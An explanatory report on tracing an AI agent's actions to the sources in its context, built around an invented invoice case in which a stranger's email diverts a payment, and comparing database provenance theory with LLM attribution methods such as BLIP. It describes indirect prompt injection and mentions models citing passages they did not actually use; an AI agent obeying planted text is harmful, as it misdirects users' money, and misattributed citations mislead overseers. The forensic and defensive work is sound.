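# Tracing an AI agent's decisions to the sources in its context

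## What it means to trace an agent's decision to a source

An AI agent is a program that lets a language model take actions, such as searching a mailbox, editing a file or moving money, as well as reply to text. The model reads text from several sources: the user's requests, documents from company systems, notes saved in memory from earlier sessions, and emails and web pages written by strangers. Tracing a decision to a source means finding out which of these texts caused it. This becomes urgent when an agent has done something harmful and someone has to establish whether the user asked for it, a document misled the model, or an outsider planted the text that led to it.

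Databases have formal models for a similar task, which is linking a row in a query's result to the stored records it came from. These models can be exact because the query specifies how the engine combined those records. A language model follows no such query, so whether the database models apply to an agent depends on what the agent does at each step and on what it could mean for an action to "come from" a source.

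### The agent loop

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop", where LLM stands for large language model. A tool is a function, such as a web search or a bank transfer, that the surrounding program runs when the model outputs a call to it.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's message. The model then generates a response. If the response is a message to the user, the turn ends. If it is a tool call, the program runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. Each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so whatever the model read at an early step is normally still in its context at a later step. A single turn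 can contain hundreds of tool calls.

The context is everything the model has in front of it when it generates a response. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, write the loop as mathematics. At step $t$ the context is

$$H_t = (T_u, A_{1:t-1}, O_{1:t-1}),$$

that is, the user's task, all the agent's earlier actions and all the observations that those actions returned. The model then draws its next action from a probability distribution that depends on this context, $A_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid H_t)$. Any tool call in the action is a pair: the name of a function and the arguments to run it with. Because the model draws its action, the same context can lead to different actions on different runs. And the distribution depends on $H_t$ as a whole, so the formula does not single out the part of the context that mattered.

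A context source is a separately identifiable piece of the agent's context, such as the user's request, an email, a web page, a tool result or a memory entry. The boundaries between sources are partly a choice. Codex keeps its prompt as a list of items, but a single tool result might contain ten emails from ten people, and a log that stores the result as one item will not separate them. The context also includes the model's own earlier output. Bolin explains that when a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents what has happened so far. An email may then remain only as a line in a summary that the model wrote.

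The decision being traced must also be specified precisely, because one tool call involves several decisions. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, examine one target at a time, either the choice of tool or the value of one argument. The same source can be irrelevant to one target and decisive for another. For example, an old address in an agent's memory has no bearing on the decision to send an email, but the agent may use it in place of the correct recipient. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) lists similar ways for an attacker's text to reach a tool call. The text may affect which tool the model selects, which values it fills in, or how it interprets the results of earlier calls.

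### Prompt injection

Ordinary programs have a separate channel for each kind of input. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents keep everything in one context, with only textual separators between the parts. The model processes this context as a single sequence, so it can mistake text from an untrusted part for text from a trusted one.

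In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C contrasts this with databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types text into a web form and the database engine runs it as a command. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the engine never treats the input as an instruction. No equivalent exists for a language model, which only predicts the next token (a fragment of text) and has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. In his example, a candidate hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's CV-scoring system to approve it for interview, and the model may comply.

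NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes direct attacks, in which the attacker is the system's main user, from indirect ones, in which a third party tampers with a resource that the model will read. The user is often the victim of an indirect attack. Only indirect attacks raise the problem of tracing, because the attacker's text arrives mixed with text from other people. In this report, prompt injection therefore means text that an outsider places in a source and that leads the agent to do what the outsider wants.

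This wording is broader than some. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) defines the attack as instructions in external content, but adds that the most effective real attacks now resemble social engineering and are as hard to spot as a lie. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) rejects the picture of "instructions hidden in data". It gives the example of an email that requests a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. If that claim is true, the agent should take it into account, and a defence that cuts the agent off from such emails would make it ignore real approvals too. A definition limited to hidden commands would also miss one of the simplest frauds, a false notice that a supplier's bank account has changed.

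### The invoice case

The invoice case is an invented example based on that fraud. Nobody ran it on a model; the agent's behavior is stipulated so that different notions of "source" can be compared on known facts.

A user asks an agent to pay the Acme invoice (request U). The agent opens the invoice (I), which gives an amount of 4,200 and the account number 111. While searching the mailbox for correspondence about Acme, it reads an email (E) in which an outsider writes that Acme's account number is now 999. The agent then calls the `transfer` tool with the amount 4,200 and the account number 999.

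The set-up is close to tasks that researchers already give to agents. *PEAR* (2025), a benchmark for agents that split planning from execution, reproduces a banking task in which the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a text file, and a script checks for a payment of 98.70 to a particular account. It is also realistic for the payment to come out almost right. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies injections that keep most of a legitimate result and change one material detail. In its example, an assistant drafts a workshop announcement from planning notes, and an attacker's addition to the notes changes only the start time, from 10 a.m. to 11 a.m. He and colleagues use the term "data flow-based adversary" for an attacker who only alters the arguments of calls that the task already requires. They consider such attacks harder to stop in general, because restricting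 the agent's tools does not help when the attack uses the same tools as the task.

All four variants of the case include the request (U) and the invoice (I), because there would be no payment without them. Saying that an email suffices therefore means that it suffices together with U and I.

- Copying: this is the case as told above. E alone supplies 999.
- Duplicate: two emails, E1 and E2, both give 999 as the new account. Either would have been enough.
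- Two-part: E1 tells the reader to follow the latest notice on payment details, without giving a number. E2 is the notice, and gives 999. Neither has any effect without the other.
- Steering: there is no false account number. The agent has two tools, `schedule_transfer` and `transfer_now`, and would ordinarily schedule the payment. A note in the context calls the payment urgent, and the agent picks `transfer_now`. The amount and the account, 4,200 and 111, come only from the invoice.

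With a real model, all of this would be a matter of degree. An email might make 999 much more likely but not certain, and finding that out would require an experiment.

### Five questions in one

The question "Which source caused this?" can mean at least five different things when asked about an agent, and the variants show where the answers differ.

Tracing a decision to a source can mean listing what the agent had read, which is the whole context at the moment of the call. This rules out some sources, since an email that the agent opened only after the transfer cannot have caused it. But the list is the same for every target, and it does not distinguish the fraudulent email's role from the invoice's.

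Tracing a decision to a source can mean finding where the agent copied a value from. This involves searching the earlier context for a value that appears in the call. In the copying variant, 999 appeared only in E. In the duplicate variant, it appeared in both emails, and comparing the text doesn't show which one the agent copied from. In the two-part variant, searching for the number finds E2 but misses E1, which contains no number. In the steering variant, the search finds only the invoice, although the note changed what happened.

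We can also ask which sources, or combinations of sources, would have been enough to produce the target. E1 and E2 are each enough in the duplicate variant, while only the pair is enough in the two-part variant.

We can also ask whether a source made a difference, meaning whether the target would have changed if that source had been missing. Without E in the copying variant, the agent pays account 111. In the duplicate variant, removing either email changes nothing because the other remains, so neither made a difference individually, even though together they diverted the payment. In the two-part variant, removing either email restores account 111, so each made a difference, though neither would have been enough alone. In the steering variant, removing the note restores `schedule_transfer`.

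Finally, someone may be asking which source had permission to determine the decision, which facts about influence can't settle. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send money to Alice without giving her account number. The agent has to look the number up with a banking tool, so the result must influence the transfer. But the user chose Alice, and needing the tool's result doesn't allow that result to change the recipient. Similarly, in the invoice case, the user's request to pay the invoice allowed the invoice to determine the amount and the account, but didn't allow a stranger's email to determine either.

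The table sets out the answers for the copying variant, target by target.

| Question | Tool: `transfer` | Amount: 4,200 | Account: 999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What had the agent read? | U, I and E | U, I and E | U, I and E |
| What did it copy? | Nothing from U, I or E; the name comes from the list of tools | The figure in I | The number in E |
| What would have sufficed? | U and I | U and I | E, alongside U and I |
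| What made a difference? | U and I, but not E | U and I, but not E | E, as well as U and I |
| What was entitled to decide? | U | I, because U refers to it | I, which gives 111 |

An investigator who reports that the email caused the transfer is wrong about two of the three targets, because the user asked for a payment and the invoice set the amount. The email changed one argument, the account, which is also the only target whose value came from a source not entitled to supply it. In the steering variant, the fault is in the choice of tool, and an investigator who checked only the arguments would find nothing wrong.

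*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how researchers record and trace what agents do, makes a related distinction between what happened in a run, what influenced the outcome and what evidence supports it. The survey notes that a false entry in an agent's memory can cause an action without providing any evidence to support it.

The five questions still apply when the payment is correct. Suppose the agent had paid 4,200 to account 111. A check like the one in the *PEAR* banking task, which looks only at the amount and the recipient, would pass even if the agent had taken the number from an outsider's email that happened to repeat it. A later email with a different number could then mislead that agent. Liao and colleagues found a real instance of hidden dependence in a baggage-booking task. The user had authorised two bags, but an out-of-date preference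 elsewhere in the context was for four. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, answered two. When the researchers deleted only the user's authorisation, it answered four; when they also deleted the old preference, it answered two again. Nothing in the first, correct answer showed that the old preference could change the model's answer.

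## How databases define provenance

A relational database stores facts as rows in tables, and a query computes a new table from the stored ones. Provenance is an account of which inputs a result came from and how the query combined them. Since 2000, database researchers have developed four main notions of it. Lineage is the set of all rows that contributed to a result. Why-provenance gives the sets of rows that are each enough to produce the result, where-provenance gives the cells the query copied a value from, and how-provenance gives how the query combined the rows. *Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) puts all four into a common notation and works out how they relate. These notions apply to single rows and cells. Coarser records of which program used which file are a separate subject, and W3C PROV is a standard format for them.

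### The invoice case as a query

The duplicate variant of the invoice case, in which two emails both give 999 as Acme's new account, fits into three tables.

| Label | Table | Contents of the row |
|---|---|---|
| U | Requests | invoice 17 |
| I | Invoices | invoice 17, payee Acme, amount 4,200, account 111 |
| E1 | Notices | message 1, payee Acme, account 999 |
| E2 | Notices | message 2, payee Acme, account 999 |

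A query in SQL, the standard database language, then produces the payment:

```
SELECT DISTINCT i.payee, i.amount, n.account
FROM Requests r, Invoices i, Notices n
WHERE r.invoice = i.invoice AND i.payee = n.payee
```

The query matches the request to the invoice by number, and the invoice to the bank notices by payee. The matching combinations of rows are U with I and E1, and U with I and E2. From each combination the query keeps only the payee, the amount and the account. The two resulting rows are identical, so `DISTINCT` merges them into one (Acme, 4,200, 999). The query behaves like an agent that always takes the account number from a bank notice rather than the invoice.

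In the two-part variant, E1 only tells the reader to follow the latest notice, and E2 is that notice, so the query has to be different. Suppose `Notices` has another column for the kind of message, and the query joins the table twice, once to find a pointer (E1) and once to find the details (E2). Only the combination of U, I, E1 and E2 matches, and it produces the same payment.

### Which rows contributed and which would suffice

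Cui, Widom and Wiener introduced lineage in 2000 for data warehouses, which collect data from many other databases. Cheney and colleagues restate the definition for a row $t$ that a single operator produces from tables $R_1, \dots, R_n$. The lineage of $t$ consists of the largest subsets $R'_1, \dots, R'_n$ of those tables that meet two conditions. First, the operator produces $t$ and nothing else when applied to the subsets. Second, every row in the subsets contributes, meaning that the operator still produces a result when that row's subset is cut down to the row alone. If a query has several operators, one traces the row back through each operator in turn, starting with the last, and takes the union of the source rows this reaches.

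In the duplicate variant, the last step is the projection, which drops columns and merges duplicates. Tracing back from it leads to both matched combinations, so the lineage is {U, I, E1, E2}. The lineage leaves out some of what the query read, such as a notice about another supplier in the same table. The two-part variant has the same lineage, however, so the lineage alone is not enough to tell whether deleting one email would have stopped the payment.

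Buneman, Khanna and Tan (2001), in *Why and Where*, defined why-provenance in a way that separates the two variants. Their starting point is the witness: any subset of the database from which the query would still produce the row. For a query $Q$, a database $D$ and a row $t$,

$$\mathrm{Wit}(Q, D, t) = \{J \subseteq D : t \in Q(J)\}.$$

Most witnesses contain unnecessary rows. In the duplicate variant, {U, I, E1}, {U, I, E2} and {U, I, E1, E2} are all witnesses, and each remains a witness when any irrelevant rows are added. If the database has twenty irrelevant rows, there are $3 \times 2^{20}$ witnesses, more than three million. Why-provenance keeps only a small "witness basis", with one set for each way the query can derive the row. The basis is {U, I, E1} and {U, I, E2} for the duplicate variant, and just {U, I, E1, E2} for the two-part variant. Cheney and colleagues proved that, for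 queries of this kind, every witness contains a member of the basis.

The basis also shows which deletions would have prevented the payment, since a deletion works if it removes at least one row from every set. In the duplicate variant, deleting U, I, or both emails would work. Finding the smallest deletion is easy here, but it is NP-hard for queries that combine joins with projection or union, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. Other methods instead score each row, for example by its responsibility or its Shapley value.

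Two queries can give the same results on every database and still differ in provenance. Suppose a programmer joins `Notices` a second time, by payee, and doesn't use the extra copy. Now E1 can pair with itself or with E2, and so can E2, so the basis gains the set {U, I, E1, E2}. The extra join can also change lineage. If a third notice, E3, gave Acme's account as 555, the join would pair it with E1 and put E3 into the lineage of the payment to 999. But the minimal sets, those that contain no smaller sufficient set, are the same for all equivalent queries.

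### The cells behind each value

*Why and Where* also introduced where-provenance, the locations from which a query extracted a value. The amount 4,200 comes from the amount cell of I. In the duplicate variant, 999 comes from the account cells of both E1 and E2, because the query merged two identical rows. In the two-part variant, 999 comes only from E2, so where-provenance omits E1, as does a text search for 999.

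Where-provenance depends heavily on how the programmer wrote the query. The query above selects `i.payee`, so the name "Acme" comes from the invoice. If it selected `n.payee`, the name would come from the two notices, even though the query only matches rows where the two names are equal. Cheney and colleagues describe a system, DBNotes, that can avoid this dependence by collecting the source cells across all equivalent versions of a query.

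They also proved that every cell in the where-provenance lies in a row of the lineage. Copying from a row is therefore evidence that the row contributed, but a row can contribute even if the query copies nothing from it.

### Provenance as algebra

How-provenance comes from Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*. They gave each stored row a label and gave each query operator a rule for computing the labels of its results. The rules use two operations: times, for rows that the query uses together, and plus, for alternative ways of getting the same row. Write $R(t)$ for the label of row $t$ in table $R$, with $R(t) = 0$ if the row is absent. The rules for join, union and projection are

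$$(R_1 \bowtie R_2)(t) = R_1(t_1) \cdot R_2(t_2),$$

$$(R_1 \cup R_2)(t) = R_1(t) + R_2(t),$$

$$(\pi_V R)(t) = \sum_{t'[V] = t} R(t').$$

Here $t_1$ and $t_2$ are the parts of $t$ that come from the two tables, and $t'[V]$ is the row $t'$ cut down to the columns in $V$. Selection multiplies a row's label by 1 if the row meets the condition and by 0 otherwise.

In the duplicate variant, the joins produce one row labelled $U \cdot I \cdot E_1$ and another labelled $U \cdot I \cdot E_2$. The projection merges them and adds the labels:

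$$U \cdot I \cdot E_1 + U \cdot I \cdot E_2 = U \cdot I \cdot (E_1 + E_2).$$

In the two-part variant, the label is $U \cdot I \cdot E_1 \cdot E_2$.

These polynomials belong to a commutative semiring, which is a set with two operations that behave much like addition and multiplication of the whole numbers from 0 up, but with no subtraction. Both operations are associative and commutative, multiplication distributes over addition, adding 0 or multiplying by 1 changes nothing, and multiplying by 0 gives 0. Green and colleagues proved that a list of standard query laws, including the rule that join distributes over union, holds for labelled tables if and only if the labels form a commutative semiring.

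Green and colleagues left out the laws $a + a = a$ and $a \cdot a = a$, so the polynomials also count repetitions. The query with the pointless extra join has the label $U \cdot I \cdot (E_1 + E_2)^2$. In one of their examples, two result rows have the same lineage, {r, s}, but different polynomials, $2r^2 + rs$ and $2s^2 + rs$. If r is unreliable, every derivation of the first row is in doubt, because r appears in both terms. The second row still has two derivations that use only s.

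Dropping the coefficients and exponents from a polynomial turns each term into a set of rows, which gives the why-provenance. The union of those sets is the lineage. In an example from *Query By Provenance* (Deutch and Gilad, 2016), a query finds trips through South America, and one trip has the label $a^2 \cdot c \cdot b$, where $a$ stands for crossing from Argentina into Brazil. Without the exponent, the label no longer shows that the traveller makes this crossing twice.

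Where-provenance cannot be recovered in this way, because the labels belong to whole rows. Cheney and colleagues prove this with a query that swaps two columns. If both columns of a row contain the value 1, the swap leaves the row and its label unchanged, but each value now comes from the other cell.

### Several questions, one polynomial

Green and colleagues also proved that one can choose the values of the labels after running the query. If each stored row is assigned a value from any commutative semiring, evaluating the polynomial with those values gives the same answer as running the query on tables that carried the values from the start. *Semiring Provenance for First-Order Model Checking* (Grädel and Tannen, 2018) describes the resulting strategy of computing provenance in as general a form as is feasible, then specialising it to questions of cost, trust or access. Slides by Green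 and colleagues give two practical motives from Orchestra, a system for sharing data between separate databases. Its users needed to set conditions on which data to trust, and to propagate a deletion in one place to everything derived from the deleted data.

The table applies this to the invoice case. The confidence scores and secrecy levels are invented.

| Question | Meaning of plus; times | Values | Duplicate variant | Two-part variant |
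|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the payment survive deletion of E1? | or; and | E1 false, the rest true | Yes | No |
| Does it survive if neither email is trusted? | or; and | E1 and E2 false, the rest true | No | No |
| How many derivations does it have? | addition; multiplication | all 1 | 2 | 1 |
| How much confidence does its best derivation deserve? | maximum; multiplication | U 1, I 0.9, E1 0.2, E2 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.018 |
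| What clearance does a reader need to see it? | lower level; higher level | U and E1 public, I confidential, E2 secret | Confidential | Secret |

When confidence scores are combined by taking the maximum, a second email never makes the payment more credible than the better email does alone. If the scores are instead independent probabilities that each row is genuine, reading the polynomial as a logical formula gives the payment in the duplicate variant a probability of $0.9 \times (1 - 0.8 \times 0.9) = 0.252$ of having a genuine derivation. The second email raises this probability from 0.18, which would be a mistake if the same fraudster sent both emails. The algebra is correct in both cases, but an investigator can't use it to determine whether two sources are independent.

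### What makes the account exact

Knowing the query gives exact provenance only because each operator has a rule for passing provenance on. Setting $E_1$ to 0 in the polynomial shows whether the payment would remain in the result if E1 were deleted, without rerunning the query. The answer covers only what this query does with these tables, not whether 999 is really Acme's account.

Database systems compute provenance eagerly or lazily. An eager system attaches labels while the query runs, which takes time and storage, but the labels remain usable if someone later deletes the source data. A lazy system works backwards from a result when someone asks for its provenance. Cui, Widom and Wiener's lazy method builds a "reverse query". In the invoice case, this would repeat the joins, keep all the columns and add the condition that the payee is Acme, the amount 4,200 and the account 999. It would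 return the two matched combinations, but only if the original tables still existed.

The classical theory is also limited to positive queries, which use only selection, projection, join, union and renaming. Adding a row can give a positive query new results but can never remove an old one, so the absence of a row is never part of the reason for a result.

This leaves out part of the invoice case. Without the fraudulent email, the agent in the copying variant would have paid account 111, but the query above would have produced no payment. Modeling the agent properly requires adding a rule that uses the account on the invoice if there is no notice for the payee, and that condition is a negation.

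### Negation and totals

SQL can express the fallback rule as a difference between two tables. The first lists the payments that the invoices call for, and the second lists those that have a notice. Subtracting the second from the first leaves the payments that should go to the invoice's own account. It is difficult to decide what provenance these remaining rows should have.

Cui, Widom and Wiener defined the lineage of a row that remains after subtraction as the row itself and the whole of the subtracted table. The lineage of an ordinary payment to 111 would then include diverted payments to unrelated suppliers. Trio, a database system for uncertain data, includes only the lineage of the remaining row. Grädel and Tannen (2019), in *Provenance Analysis for Logic and Games*, say that attempts to add difference to the semiring framework have also led to divergent approaches.

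One of these adds an operation called monus, written $\ominus$, to the semiring. *Provenance of HAVING Queries in Semirings with Monus* (Sen, Karmakar and colleagues, 2026) defines $x \ominus y$ as the smallest $z$ for which $x \le y + z$. For whole numbers, this is ordinary subtraction that stops at zero, so $1 \ominus 2 = 0$. For polynomials, it subtracts the coefficients of identical terms.

Applying this to the duplicate variant gives the wrong result. The payment to 111 starts with the label $U \cdot I$, and the row to be subtracted has the label $U \cdot I \cdot E_1 + U \cdot I \cdot E_2$. The polynomials have no term in common, so nothing cancels and the label is still $U \cdot I$. Setting every variable to 1 gives 1, which would mean that the payment to 111 went ahead. In fact the notices diverted it, and if each row has the value 1 from the start, the calculation correctly gives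 $1 \ominus 2 = 0$. So it is no longer safe to compute the polynomial first and choose the values later.

Grädel and Tannen instead give absence its own label. The label of a negated statement doesn't in general follow from the label of the statement, so they first rewrite the formula until negation applies only to single facts. Each possible fact $x$ is then paired with $\bar{x}$, which stands for its absence, and $x \cdot \bar{x} = 0$. If E1 and E2 are the only possible notices, the payment to 111 has the label $U \cdot I \cdot \bar{E}_1 \cdot \bar{E}_2$. This works, but it requires a finite list of all the facts that might have been present, and it is hard to see what that list would be for a mailbox that strangers can write to.

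Totals cause a different problem. Pintor, Costa and Moreira (2025), in *A DBMS-independent approach for capturing provenance polynomials through query rewriting*, give an example from a telephone network, in which a query adds up the durations of three events, 100, 150 and 100, to get 350. The polynomial for the result is $t_1 t_5 + t_2 t_6 + t_4 t_5$. It identifies the rows that the query joined but not the durations, so one cannot use it to find what the total would be without $t_2$. An extension of the theory solves this by attaching each number to its term:

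$$t_1 t_5 \otimes 100 + t_2 t_6 \otimes 150 + t_4 t_5 \otimes 100.$$

Setting $t_2$ to 0 now gives 200. But if the query then keeps only totals above 150, the label must also contain a comparison, and whether the comparison is true depends on which rows are present.

SQL expresses such conditions with the keyword `HAVING`. For example, an agent might accept a new account number only if at least two notices agree on it. With E1 and E2 in the mailbox, the payment then needs both, as in the two-part variant. If the agent instead accepts a new number only when exactly one notice gives it, a second notice would block the payment. The provenance then has to include absence again: E1 without E2, or E2 without E1.

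Earlier work left the comparison inside the label as a formal expression. Sen and colleagues point out that this expression does not resolve to true or false in the semirings needed to calculate probabilities. They instead use the possible worlds, the different selections of rows that might be present, to build a label from ordinary semiring operations and monus. They check the result against another way of writing a condition on a count, which joins a table to itself instead of counting. They prove that the two methods agree if $1 + a = 1$ for every $a$ in the semiring and times distributes over monus.

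Truth values and confidence scores have both properties, but provenance polynomials and why-provenance have neither. Times does not distribute over monus for polynomials, since $(E_1 + E_2) \cdot (E_1 \ominus E_2)$ is $E_1^2 + E_1 E_2$, but multiplying out before subtracting gives only $E_1^2$. An earlier paper had claimed that it does for both polynomials and why-provenance, and Sen and colleagues corrected this with machine-checked proofs. Their guarantee for counting conditions therefore does not cover these two kinds of label, which carry the most detail about how a result arose.

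### Choices that copy nothing

A conditional expression can represent the steering variant, with N for the note that calls the payment urgent:

```
if N.urgent
then (transfer_now, I.amount, I.account)
else (schedule_transfer, I.amount, I.account)
```

The where-provenance of the amount and the account is the two invoice cells they were copied from. The tool name has no where-provenance because it is a constant in the program. The note is not in the where-provenance of any of these values because it supplies none of them. It determines which branch of the program runs, which is called a control dependence.

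Rewriting the first branch as a join with a table of urgent notes lets why-provenance include the note, because the sufficient set becomes {U, I, N}. But that set applies to the whole row, so it doesn't show that the note affected only the tool. The other branch, in which the agent schedules the payment because no note is urgent, again needs negation.

Cheney, Ahmed and Acar proposed dependency provenance to cover such cases in *Provenance as Dependency Analysis* (2007). According to *Provenance Traces* (2008), dependency provenance labels are correct when they link each part of the input to every part of the output that may change if that input part changes. The idea comes from programming research on program slicing, which finds the parts of a program that can affect a chosen value, and on non-interference, a security property that requires public outputs to stay the same when secret inputs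 change.

In the steering variant, changing the note can change the tool but not the amount or the account, so only the tool depends on the note. Under the fallback rule, a payment to 111 depends on the `Notices` table even when that table is empty, because adding a notice would divert the payment. The definition can also be narrower than lineage. In the original join query, row I is in the lineage, but nothing in the result depends on its account cell, because the query never reads that cell.

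No algorithm can find exactly the right dependencies for every query in the language that Cheney, Ahmed and Acar consider. A part of the input may be a whole table, and ruling out a dependence on it would require showing that no possible replacement for the table could change the output. They therefore approximate the dependencies, either while the query runs or from its text alone.

A simple approximation for a conditional is to take the labels of the condition and add them to whatever the chosen branch returns. In the expression above, the branch returns the tool, the amount and the account together, so all three receive the note's label. For the amount and the account, this is a false alarm. It disappears if the programmer puts only the tool name inside the conditional:

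```
(if N.urgent then transfer_now else schedule_transfer,
 I.amount, I.account)
```

The approximations may include too many dependencies, but they never leave out a real one. If a value lacks a source's label, an investigator can therefore conclude that changing that source alone would not have changed the value. The source may have made no difference even when the value does carry its label.

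## Applying database provenance to a language model

Database provenance is exact because queries behave predictably. To carry it over to an agent, an investigator would treat the context as the database and the tool call as the result, and would need five things to be true:

- The investigator knows the operation that turned the inputs into the result.
- The input divides into units that can stay or go separately.
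- Nothing outside those units affects the result.
- The same input always gives the same output.
- Adding an input never undoes a result, as in the positive queries of the classical theory.

None of these is strictly true of a language model, though some come close. Researchers have found two ways around this. One is to run the model on parts of its input and compare the answers to recover provenance. The other is to use the model only to extract the data and write a database query, then run the query to compute the answer, which makes the provenance exact.

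### How far the assumptions hold

Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers fixed in training, can write down the arithmetic behind its output. This arithmetic is less useful for tracing sources than a database query is, because a language model combines information from the whole context many times before it produces a token. A rule that passed source labels through the arithmetic would attach nearly every source to nearly every output. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran, 2026) therefore treats the model as a black box. Its system, BLIP, starts from an answer the model has already given and searches for a small part of the text from which the model gives the same answer.

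Dividing the input into units is also harder than in a database, because the meaning of a sentence, unlike that of a row, often depends on what else is present. BLIP uses sentences as its units, and in one case it returned a sentence beginning "we employed 29,239 people" along with an earlier mention of Amazon. The model needed the earlier mention to identify "we", although readers who knew whose report it was did not. The two-part variant of the invoice case has a similar problem. The instruction in E1 is to follow the latest notice on payment details, so deleting E2 also changes which notice is the latest. If the mailbox holds an older, genuine notice, the agent will then follow that one.

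A database query can only return values from its tables or its own text, but a language model can also answer from its weights. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) measured how often this happens when a model is given retrieved passages to answer from and cite. They replaced a value in the passages, such as a year, with a false one and asked the question again. If the model still gave the original value, they counted the claim as coming from memory. Across six open models with up to 14 billion parameters, between 1.2% and 15.7% of classifiable claims were counted as coming from memory. The four larger models still attached a citation to 89% to 100% of these claims.

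The first version of their experiment also shows how easily a list of inputs can be incomplete. The researchers edited the passages but not the titles, so a passage headed "2016 Summer Olympics" still gave the model the original year. The unedited titles roughly doubled the measured rates.

An account number like 999 is unlikely to be in a model's weights, but the weights also determine how much the model relies on its context. *When Context Misleads* (2026) tested six frontier models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave the answer suggested by a misleading context in 40% of cases, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 82%. A set of sources that is sufficient for one model may therefore not be sufficient for another, which might read the same fraudulent email and still pay account 111.

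Repeatability depends on the model and on how the provider runs it. Setting the "temperature" to 0 makes a model always choose the most probable token instead of drawing one at random, but even then the answers can differ. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a server processes many users' requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order of the arithmetic and therefore the rounding. Lin and colleagues ran 500 questions from each of three datasets 50 times at temperature 0. Depending on the model and the dataset, the most common answer accounted for 97% to 99.8% of the runs, counting differently worded but equivalent answers as the same.

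Current commercial models are less steady. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic*, had seven models, each through two services, judge whether documents about a medical device met a requirement. Suzuki sent each of 70 prompts five times on each of two days, and in 12 of the 14 combinations of model and service the verdict changed on at least one prompt. Within a single day, the verdict changed on 6 of the 70 prompts for GPT-6 Astra through OpenAI's own service, and on 11 for Claude Opus 5.5 through Anthropic's. Eight of the combinations didn't allow a temperature of 0, and Google's four accepted the setting, but it had no effect. An open model, Gemma 4 31B, gave identical output every time it received the same prompt, across all 700 runs, on a server that Suzuki's company had configured to remove the effect of batching.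 So an investigator can get repeatable output, but perhaps not from the model that made the payment. Without repeatability, a single run can't show that deleting a source changed the answer, because the answer might have changed anyway.

The assumption that adding an input never undoes a result fails in the copying variant, where adding the fraudulent email undoes the payment to 111. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) reports that irrelevant text also flips individual predictions in ways that are not visible in average accuracy.

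To trace the payment to account 999, we need to know whether further text could have undone it. Suppose the mailbox also contains a genuine warning (W), in which Acme says that its account has not changed, and a forged message (F) that withdraws the warning. F has no effect without W. After reading the request, the invoice and the fraudulent email, the agent pays account 999. If it also reads W, it pays account 111, and if it then reads F, it pays account 999 again. A positive query could not behave this way, because adding data to its input never removes a result.

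### How BLIP finds a sufficient set

BLIP takes a question $Q$, a text $T$ made up of sentences, and a model $L$, whose answer on the full text is $A = L(T, Q)$. It also needs a test of whether two answers are equivalent. For a zip code or a yes-or-no answer, this can be exact equality. For other answers, BLIP asks a language model whether the two mean the same thing, a judgement that five models got right about 94% of the time on 2,000 labelled pairs. Lin and colleagues then define three increasingly strict notions:

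- A part $P$ of the text is a **verifiable provenance** if $L(P, Q)$ is equivalent to $A$, meaning that the model gives the same answer from $P$ alone.
- A verifiable provenance is **minimal** if deleting any single sentence from it changes the answer.
- A verifiable provenance is **strictly minimal** if no smaller part of it is a verifiable provenance.

A verifiable provenance corresponds to a witness in a database, and a strictly minimal one to a minimal witness. BLIP's "minimal" is weaker, because it requires only that no single element can be deleted. Programmers call this property 1-minimality, a term from delta debugging, which is a method for shrinking an input that makes a program fail. *DDOR* (2026) uses delta debugging to find the part of a prompt that makes a model refuse needlessly.

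Testing every subset of $n$ sentences would take $2^n$ calls to the model. Starting from the full text and deleting one sentence at a time is feasible but slow. On Qasper, a dataset of questions about scientific papers, it takes over two hours and costs more than 100 times as much as answering the original question.

BLIP saves most of this work by pruning the text before it considers single sentences. It cuts the text into 20 equal blocks and ranks them by relevance to the question and the answer, using either a language model or embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. BLIP can then add blocks one at a time, most relevant first, until the model gives the original answer. If this takes $k$ blocks, the model reads $1 + 2 + \dots + k = k(k+1)/2$ blocks in total. Alternatively, BLIP can find the cut-off by binary search, testing the top half of the ranking first.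 Binary search requires less reading when the answer depends on many blocks. With 20 blocks, the two methods require about the same amount of reading when $k$ is a little over 8, so the recommended version adds blocks one at a time up to that point and then switches to binary search.

BLIP then deletes sentences from the result one at a time, starting from the end, and puts a sentence back if the model no longer gives the answer. It repeats this until a full pass deletes nothing. A faster version tries to delete one sentence, then two, then four, and returns to one after a failure. Starting from the end leaves the beginning of the prompt unchanged between calls, so the provider can reuse earlier computation and charge less for it.

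The example with the warning shows why one pass isn't enough. Suppose each source counts as one unit and the order is U, I, E, W, F. In the first pass, BLIP keeps F, because without it the agent would heed the warning. It then deletes W and keeps E, I and U. In the second pass, F no longer has a warning to withdraw, so BLIP deletes it too, leaving U, I and E.

Lin and colleagues tested BLIP on five datasets of 500 questions each. With GPT-4o mini, finding a minimal provenance with the recommended method cost 1.1 to 1.4 times as much as answering the question, and the result contained about 3% to 11% of the text. The result always reproduced the answer because BLIP accepts a deletion only after checking that the answer is unchanged. A more informative test used two sets of questions about tables for which the correct rows were known. BLIP returned exactly those rows for 96% to 100% of the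 questions.

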